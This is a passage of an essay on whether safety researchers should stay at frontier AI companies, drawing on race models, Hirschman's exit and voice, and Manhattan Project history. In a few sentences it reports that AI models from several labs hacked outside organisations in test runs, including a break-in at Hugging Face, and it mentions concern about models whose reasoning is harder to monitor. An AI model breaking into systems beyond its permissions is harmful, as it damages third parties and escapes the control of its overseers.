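Anthropic has some evidence for this argument. It invested early in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It was the first to promise embedded evaluators, and it held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

The year's accidents are harder to interpret. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked other organisations. Anthropic found three cases in a review of 141,000 test runs and announced them on its website. Google disclosed its own three after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. The difference suggests Anthropic may be more open about its failures, but it's weak evidence that its models fail less often. The Bloomberg columnist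 adds that Anthropic doesn't seem to have many more safety staff than its rivals, and that it recently refused a British AI security agency access to its latest model.

Nobody has measured the gap in risk between companies. If it were 2 points instead of 10, the gain in the example would be only 0.4 points, and speeding up the race very slightly would cancel it.

The most disputed piece of evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the old version, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest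 protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

So Anthropic used "better us than a less careful company" as a reason to become less strict. A company that pauses until everyone overtakes it has a q of zero, so the gain disappears. But each time a company drops a precaution to keep up, it becomes more like the companies it wanted to beat. If its own risk rose from 20% to 25%, the gain in the example would halve to 1 point.

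*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends a change to the policy that its author pushed for. It argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. It concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. An employee who joined because of that promise should therefore reassess how careful the company is, since her original evidence has changed.

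### What does it do with its lead?

The embedded evaluators are the best recent example of a race to the top, since Anthropic promised them first and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the promise but says that neither company is giving the evaluators full employee-like access. He also thinks that Anthropic sets off both a race towards better safety and a race towards superintelligence. That's a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate, as he believes. Amodei himself says that a company in second place can still drive a race to the top to some extent.

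Anthropic has also long argued that leading in AI gives it a say in Washington, which it can use to press for strong rules. In October 2026, a draft federal bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill undercuts this justification.

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and great enough to kill or badly hurt over 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other federal agency could halt a model by itself. The bill would also override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

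Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that each order would expire after 45 days. He wasn't sure that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. The danger Hubinger describes is spread over a decade, so it is far less urgent than that.

Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft, saying it would let the government block dangerous deployments and require independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House. Anthropic also had reason to distrust federal officials. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* reports that the Trump administration had banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most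 advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepts that worry but says the draft could have let state attorneys general go to the same court.

After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

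The third premise compares Anthropic with whoever would lead in its place. If Bullock is right, that comparison favours Anthropic even though a stronger bill existed. But Hashim fears that a weak law would prevent a stronger one later. If so, Anthropic's influence would have made things worse, whatever its rivals would have proposed.

### Does it speed up the race?

Amodei concedes that leading the field also accelerates it. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with help from AI. That estimate doesn't measure d, which depends on how much Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals. Coxon thought the companies were gambling with people's lives.

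On 30 November, Amodei announced that, to slow down, Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. He recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

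Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

*Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and can't check the new one. It still accepts that something was delayed, because the company also reported a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The company kept shipping products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November.

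Amodei answers that six weeks is substantial when rivals are only a few months behind. If so, Anthropic has given up some of its chance of leading to lower the risk, which a company that cared only about winning wouldn't do. But he presents the measures as experiments, so an employee can't yet count on them lasting.

Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. The inequality suggests a further problem with the promise, which is that Anthropic might build its own models safely and still make the world more dangerous by making everyone else hurry.

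### When every company says it

Alberto says xAI was founded to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. If every founder reasons this way, the result is a crowded race that none of them says they want.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams building AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose. A team whose "enmity" (e) towards its rivals is 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a team whose enmity is 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

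Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of winning safely. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't expect to stay ahead if it chooses more safety than that. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.3 or less, which leaves at least a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, that minimum falls to 40%.

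A new team usually makes this worse because it tends to narrow the lead. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two averages a third with two teams and a quarter with three. At full enmity, adding the third team raises the average chance of disaster from about 67% to 75%. That 8-point increase is four times the gain in the earlier example.

These figures are not forecasts, and the model assumes that all teams care equally about safety, whereas Anthropic claims to care more. Still, the model shows why caring more may not be enough. A careful company with a small lead has to cut safety or let a rival overtake it. "Better us than them" is also a form of enmity, so the more firmly the companies believe it, the less safety any of them can maintain without falling behind.

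When employees at four AI companies each say theirs is the safest, one group may well be right, but no more than one can be. An employee can't tell which company is safest from her colleagues' sincerity, because employees at the other companies have sincere colleagues too. With nothing else to go on, she should give her own company a one in four chance of being the safest. She needs evidence that outsiders can see and that differs between companies, such as what each company discloses before a journalist asks.

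A weaker claim, "we are more careful than the worst company", could be true of three of the four at once. (Psychologists call excusing your conduct by pointing to something worse "advantageous comparison", but the comparison may still be accurate.) Each of the three could use the claim to justify racing against the fourth, and each would add to the pressure on the other two. If the three could trust each other to slow down, only the fourth would give them a reason to hurry.

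## "I can do more from the inside"

A company can be safer than its rivals without any particular employee having made it so. "I can do more from the inside" is a claim about what one person adds to the company, and it usually runs three claims together:

1. Access: some safety research needs the company's unreleased models, its computing power, or its records of what the models did.
2. Voice: an employee who objects can change what the company decides.
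3. Presence: in a crisis someone may have to refuse an order or raise the alarm, and that person needs to be there already.

An employee can have any of these without the others. Someone who studies the inside of a model may need access to it every day but have no say over its release. A policy adviser may see the chief executive every week but never run an experiment. So when a researcher is asked about her voice in the company's decisions, describing her access to its models doesn't answer the question.

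### What only employees can study

Nicholas Carlini, who looks for security flaws in AI models, makes a good case for access. He moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025, though he could have started a non-profit instead. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that at a company training large models he could influence their design before they were deployed. He thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. If the job was terrible, he could also leave after two months and hurt only himself, whereas he would have owed a non-profit's donors two or three years. He joined for one year and planned to reconsider then.

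But Carlini had already worked at one frontier company, Google DeepMind, and left because its leadership had made it harder to publish his research. He expected better of Anthropic after more than 20 hours of conversations with its staff, though he admitted that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. Access is much less useful if the company won't let researchers share their findings.

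Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers never to join a frontier company, accepts that insiders have done landmark research. He doubts that one more safety researcher would improve the odds much. He argues that the companies put far more effort into making models stronger than into safety, and that they will use any safety research that helps make models stronger. Confidentiality agreements may also keep the most important findings inside the company.

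An extra person often matters more to a small effort than to a large one, so the small size of safety teams doesn't show that one more person adds little. Rogero's argument also depends on his claim that the companies' safety work is mostly the wrong kind. He says that no company has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people. Hubinger agrees that there is no plan yet, but he can reply that this is why someone has to look for one.

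Outsiders can now do some of this work too. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of the evaluation group METR "employee-like access" to its hardware, offices and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Under the deal, employees can share most information with METR, but not the designs of the models. OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. A researcher who stays for the access should therefore ask whether she could do the same work at METR, though she probably couldn't if it depends on the models' designs.

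### Why voice needs exit

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways of responding to an organisation in decline. People can leave, which he called exit, or object and try to change it, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain.

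Hirschman's example supports staying, because if everyone who worries about safety leaves an AI company at the first disappointment, nobody will be left to object. But he also thought that objections work best when managers believe the person objecting might leave. Suppose a safety team asks for a delay that would cost the company $5 million, and replacing the team would cost $20 million. A manager who cares only about money should agree if he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the team will quit if he refuses. If he is sure the team will never quit, he has no such reason to agree. Unvested shares also weaken the threat, because he knows the team would lose them by quitting.

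In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strong a credible threat to quit can be. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports that more than 730 of them signed a letter saying they might join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within days. The signatories had somewhere else to go, and there were too many of them to replace. But they used that power to get a chief executive reinstated, and safety staff have never made a threat on a similar scale.

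Wiblin thinks the same fear makes public pressure work on AI companies. He argued in his podcast that companies worry their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 to do much the same job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a company's commitment to safety might become an important factor in the competition for staff. Experienced researchers were reportedly getting offers as high as $10 million. When a rival wants to hire the same people, their objections therefore carry more weight with their employer, even if they never leave.

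A customer can escape a bad car by not buying it, but a researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with what it builds. Hirschman saw that when an organisation's product affects everyone, its members may feel less able to leave the worse things get. He even argued that when a powerful government is on a dangerous course, it may be good that some enlightened officials are too spineless to resign, because they will still be inside when the crisis comes. But he also thought that officials overrate their influence. Even a tiny say over something so powerful seems too valuable to give up, so they stay when they no longer change anything.

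### Staying quiet to stay effective

James C. Thomson, an East Asia specialist, left the White House in 1966 and tried to explain in "How Could Vietnam Happen?" (1968) why so few officials had spoken out against the war. He blamed what he called the "effectiveness trap", in which an official with doubts keeps quiet so that his superiors will still listen to him on later issues. He doesn't resign either, because he would then lose all influence. Each silence may be sensible on its own, but he can go through a whole career without using the influence he has saved.

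Speaking up didn't always help. Thomson also described the "domestication of dissenters". George Ball, a senior diplomat, argued against escalation so often that his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. Everyone felt better for having heard him out, but the war continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. The test for a safety researcher is therefore whether a decision changed after she spoke, because a manager can listen politely to every objection without acting on any of them.

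Safety staff also hold back some of their views. One researcher at a frontier company has written that people should assume anyone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind in public. He thinks this is a real drawback but worth accepting. If he says in meetings what he leaves out in public, he isn't in Thomson's trap.

In "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964), Hannah Arendt discussed Germans who said they had kept their posts under the Nazis to prevent something worse. She replied that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil, and that the regime used lesser evils to get officials used to greater ones. Staff at AI companies face nothing like that regime and can resign safely, but they could still get used to things that would once have shocked them.

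Yet some people who stayed did prevent harm. Georg Duckwitz, a Nazi party member, worked for the German legation in Copenhagen. In September 1943 he learned that the deportation of Denmark's Jews was about to begin. He told Danish politicians, who warned the Jewish community, and more than 7,000 Jews escaped to Sweden. Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer, saw the gassings at Belzec in 1942 and told a Swedish diplomat he met on a train, but his report had no effect. Both men passed on what they had learned from the inside, but Duckwitz reached people who were able to act on it.

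To make a difference in a crisis, Maya, the alignment researcher from the earlier example, must still work at the company, learn of the danger, speak up, and persuade somebody who can act. If she has a 50% chance of completing each step after completing the earlier ones, her chance of completing all four is about 6%. With enough lives at stake, that could still be a good reason to stay. Rogero thinks newcomers would do worse. He expects companies to restrict sensitive information to senior staff, some of whom already say privately that they plan to raise the alarm. He adds that whistleblowers usually get only one attempt, so they may wait too long for clearer evidence.

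### Where insiders seem to have changed something

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a week OpenAI said that it would not take anyone's vested shares and began releasing former staff from the agreements. The reversal depended on a journalist and on people who had left, one of whom had refused to sign. Current staff probably mattered indirectly, because the company pays them partly in shares and needs them to trust that they will keep those shares. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June, even after the reversal, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing their concerns.

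The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 is harder to judge. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The same day, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

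But the signatories were asking for something their employers already said they wanted. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow down, and that Altman and Hassabis had called for an international watchdog. Amodei himself signed, and nearly half the signatories in akrolsmir's copy of the list worked for him. Nobody threatened to leave. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave OpenAI's leaders their own reason to talk about slowing down.

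The statement may have mattered more for what employees learned about each other. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge". A worried researcher who thinks she is alone will probably keep quiet, but may speak up once she knows hundreds of colleagues agree. The statement's wording also spread. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Eight days later, Amodei used the phrase in the title of his essay.

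Between those two dates, Coxon resigned. The Irish Times reported that staff at several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and that some urged their top executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei's essay and his rivals' endorsements all came within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

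Anthropic, at least, followed its words with action. It delayed its next model, moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Coxon's exit and the staff who spoke up from inside probably both contributed to this result. Nobody can say how much each contributed, and executives may already have been moving the same way. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said publicly what "we've all been saying". Saying it privately hadn't been enough, so his leaving seems to have made a difference. But outsiders could have dismissed him as one unhappy former employee if Hubinger and others who were staying hadn't agreed with him. An insider may also have played a part earlier. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that METR's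 report on the Hugging Face break-in had shocked him, and Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact for that investigation.

### Where insiders lost

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over four years. The amount was fixed, so it would have been only 2% of OpenAI's computing power once the total had grown tenfold. The team still didn't get it. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time" before he left, according to Fortune (2024).

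This is strong evidence against relying on voice. The promise was public, the team's leaders were about as senior as safety staff can be, and both of them left. After dissolving the team, OpenAI set up a safety committee with Altman on it. The company apparently preferred losing the team to giving it what it had asked for, and even a credible threat to leave doesn't work on a company with that preference. The team's work might still have been worth doing with the computing power it had, and Leike was able to continue his work at Anthropic.

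On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been outspoken. On 11 September Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three had also warned colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning in readable words, and Balesni had been trying to get companies to agree to preserve this.

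OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its rules on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the fired researchers had admitted, but did not say what the breach was. They said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

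In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking anything to the press. They said Korbak's contact with METR was part of his job, and Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents with outsiders. They said Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email, using access she had already asked the company to remove, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI also objected to their use of disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted app. OpenAI replied that it hadn't approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason.

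Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right. If OpenAI's is, staff can criticise the company freely as long as they protect its secrets, but if the researchers' is, staff who work closely with outside groups can lose their jobs without a written explanation. On either account, OpenAI ended the researchers' access, voice and presence in a single afternoon. Anyone who stays quiet now so that she can be there during a later crisis has to allow for the chance that she will have lost her job by then.

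The three may have achieved something before OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak had argued that METR should get more access to investigate the break-in. OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry, but METR's report still influenced Coxon. Another employee might have dealt with METR just as well, so Korbak's contribution is unclear. Being able to quit didn't protect the three, because OpenAI was willing to lose them. Korbak now says that former colleagues are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. If so, the dismissals have also weakened the influence of people who still work there.

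### How to find out whether influence is real

Maya can't observe what the company would have decided without her, so before each decision she hopes to influence, she should write down how likely she thinks the company is to choose the safer option if she says nothing. Afterwards she should add what she asked for, who else asked for it, what the company did, and whether anyone had threatened to quit or a journalist had called. For research that depends on access, she should note what the company changed because of it and whether an outside evaluator could have found the same thing.

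Each time she stays quiet to protect her standing, she should also write down which later issue she is saving her influence for. If two years pass and she has never used that influence, she is probably in Thomson's trap.

Suppose she records 20 decisions and thinks the company would have chosen the safer option in 40% of them, or eight, without her. If the company chose it in 12, she may have changed four decisions. But if the decisions are independent, the company would choose the safer option 12 or more times about 6% of the time even without her. Colleagues who made the same requests also deserve some of the credit.

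The result depends heavily on her first estimate, because the more pessimistic she is about what the company would do without her, the more influence she will seem to have. She could ask a colleague with no stake in the answer to make the same forecasts, and keep both sets on the company's own systems because they will contain confidential information. If the colleague says 60%, they would have expected 12 safer choices without Maya, and the number of decisions she appears to have changed falls from four to zero.

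## Nuclear weapons scientists: the same reasons in an earlier case

Maya would need years of records to learn whether her reasons for staying are sound, but we already know what happened with the scientists who built the first atomic bomb. Many of them joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Their reason was similar to "better us than a less careful company", though their rival was far worse. Germany turned out to have no serious bomb programme, but the work continued and almost everyone stayed.

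### Why Joseph Rotblat left

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in February 1939, while still in Poland, that splitting uranium atoms could produce a huge explosion. He thought scientists had no business making such a weapon and tried to forget the idea. That August he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on the bomb. Wertenstein wouldn't advise him, but said he wouldn't work on it himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and by the end of the year Rotblat was doing experiments for a bomb in Liverpool.

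Rotblat told himself that Britain needed the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In a passage of his memoir that Miller (2005) reproduces in *leaving manhatten project*, he admits to "flaws in my rationalization". He came to think that Hitler would probably have destroyed London from his bunker even if Germany faced retaliation. So deterrence might have failed even if Germany had been close to a bomb.

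Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, in January 1944. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he saw at once how enormous the American effort was and doubted that Germany could match it. He carried on in case the Germans had found a shortcut. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In October, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

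Even Rotblat stayed for about nine months after his doubts began. The delay doesn't show he was making excuses, because the evidence came in slowly. British intelligence had dismissed the German programme as a threat by the end of 1943, but Groves wanted more proof, and the Allies were not certain until spring 1945. A small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb could still justify a great deal of work. But someone who accepts any remaining doubt as sufficient reason to continue will almost never see enough evidence to stop.

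Rotblat's colleagues didn't know why he left, so his departure could not influence them. The security service had a file claiming that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the agents had invented the key conversations, but the intelligence chief at Los Alamos still forbade him to say why he was going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, this was partly true.

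In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) gave his reasons publicly for the first time, 40 years after he left. People who leave, like those who stay, can make their motives sound better than they were, and historians have discussed other factors that may have contributed to his decision.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat heard colleagues give several reasons for staying, some before he left and some long afterwards. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. The scientists who gave this reason thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Others were willing to wait until the war was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the fighting with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and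 that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Waiting for the test left the scientists only three weeks between the test on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. By then the army had its weapon and needed the scientists much less. Saving lives would be a good reason to stay if the bomb shortened the war, which historians still dispute.

Richard Feynman was a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 BBC interview, he said that he joined the atomic bomb project because of the German threat, then worked so hard that he forgot why he had started. When Germany was defeated, he stayed on without reconsidering. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral.

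Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, did stop to think. In early 1945 he called a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb, and about 20 people came to discuss why they were still building it when Germany was nearly beaten. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had advised Wilson not to hold the meeting, but he came and dominated it. He pointed out that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to found the United Nations. If nobody had demonstrated the bomb by then, the delegates would be planning the peace without knowing about it. The scientists also suspected that the army would try to keep the bomb secret after the war. They agreed to finish the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson calls this argument a "rationalization".

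The argument had some merit. When the UN's General Assembly first met, in January 1946, its members knew about the bomb, and their first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. But the delegates in San Francisco signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, almost three weeks before the test. The scientists' new reason for continuing depended on meeting that deadline, yet they kept working after they missed it.

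Glenn Seaborg, who worked on the project in Chicago, defended it more firmly. He told the Academy of Achievement that young people who call the bomb a mistake didn't live through the time when its builders thought they were losing a race with Hitler. This is a good defence of starting the work, but it doesn't explain why the work continued for the ten weeks between Germany's surrender and the first test.

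For some scientists, the war with Japan was probably a reason to work on the bomb from the start, not a substitute for the war with Germany. Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, recalled in the San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later* that many of his school friends had already died in the war. He also knew that Japanese troops had made captured soldiers from New Mexico walk the Bataan Death March. Anyone who had joined to help win the whole war still had a reason to stay after Germany surrendered.

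In the *Phillip Morrison Interview* (1999), Philip Morrison, who arrived in August 1944, described himself as "enlisted for the duration". A soldier doesn't reconsider his service each time an enemy retreats, and a large project would struggle if everyone on it kept reconsidering whether to stay. But someone who enlists lets the government decide what the work is for, and Groves already had the Soviet Union in mind.

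### Trying to change the decision from inside

Seaborg and six colleagues did ask the government to think again. They belonged to a committee led by the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards, if the UN and the American public approved.

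The committee warned that a surprise attack would destroy trust and could start an arms race, in which other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. It was proved right when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But its warning didn't influence the decision to use the bomb. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June 1945, and nine days later the officials and scientists advising President Truman on the bomb reaffirmed their view that there was no alternative to using it.

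Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, tried a petition. He sent an early version to colleagues at other sites, with a letter arguing that if they kept silent, they would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. That version asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. According to *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, he rewrote it to win more support. The final version, dated 17 July, had about 70 signatures, roughly ten more than the early one.

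The petition then went up the chain of command to Groves, who disliked Szilard and held it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Franck and Szilard had access to the project and were present at the critical moment, but they had almost no influence. They made their requests after the scientists had done most of the work, so even a threat to quit would have come too late to have much effect. Secrecy laws also prevented them from appealing to the public. But Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb either. He had more influence after the war, when he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. Former colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos joined him in it.

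### How the Livermore scientists saw their work

The race against Hitler lasted only a few years, but scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California went on designing nuclear weapons for decades, so they needed a lasting justification. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied them for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. Then he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and was struck by how passionately the man believed his work was important and honourable. Three years later, in 1987, Gusterson moved to Livermore to live among the weapons scientists and interview them, according to MIT News. Secrecy was so strict that one scientist's wife first learned what her husband worked on when she sat in on his interview.

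Critics said these scientists lived with their work by never thinking about it. A passage from the book, reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. He believed most employees had come for the pay and had given little thought to whether the work was moral. The writer Debra Rosenthal also reported that weapons scientists at two other laboratories never discussed the ethics of their work.

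Gusterson disagreed that the scientists were simply suppressing their doubts. He found that through life at the laboratory they came to believe in deterrence, the idea that a country builds nuclear weapons so that nobody will dare to use them. Gusterson told Guernica that most of the scientists were quite sure the weapons would never be used. He said that some Christians at the laboratory, however, thought their designs were part of God's plan to end the world in fire.

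Several parts of local life supported the belief in deterrence. Livermore's churches held very different views on the weapons from their national organisations, according to Yee's (1998) review of the book *Nuclear Rites*. Getting a security clearance and working on a nuclear test both marked a newcomer's acceptance into the group. A test was a hard technical problem, and solving it reassured the scientists that competent people could control these weapons. According to the MIT Technology Review, this feeling of mastery carried over to deterrence. That step is the weakest, because a bomb exploding as planned doesn't show how a frightened president will behave in a crisis. A safety researcher who has fixed many faults in AI models could make the same mistake about controlling a superintelligence.

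The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called the scientists' confidence a form of denial, which would mean they were hiding a fear from themselves. If Gusterson was right, most of them had no such fear, and accusing them of secret guilt would be misplaced. Either way, they could have been wrong about deterrence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that could be because deterrence works or because the world has been lucky.

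The Livermore scientists could reconcile their consciences with their jobs by believing that nuclear war wouldn't happen. Safety staff who speak publicly about extinction haven't settled their doubts this way. Hubinger, for example, puts the probability of extinction at more than 10%, so he needs a different justification.

### When a reason outlives its premise

When the German threat disappeared, scientists at Los Alamos found new reasons to keep building the bomb. Wilson's group at least discussed whether to go on, but Feynman never reconsidered. If fear of Germany had really kept someone there, they should have reconsidered once that fear was gone.

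Suppose 100 scientists say they joined because of Germany. Only 50 of them actually stay because they fear Germany, and the other 50 would stay whatever happened. When the threat disappears, 35 of the first group leave, and 15 reconsider and find another good reason to stay. The second group also finds a new reason. Of the 65 who remain, 50 are rationalising, so the proportion of scientists who are rationalising has risen from 50% to 77%.

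These numbers are invented, but they show why a quick change of reasons is suspicious. But all 65 might give the same new reason, that the bomb will end the war with Japan sooner, and only evidence about the war can show whether that reason is good.

When safety staff say "better us than a less careful company", their premise still holds, because their rivals exist and are only a few months behind. If all those rivals made a binding agreement to slow down, much of that premise would no longer hold. Staff who then continued at full speed for some new reason, without reconsidering their decision, would be in the position of Rotblat's colleagues.

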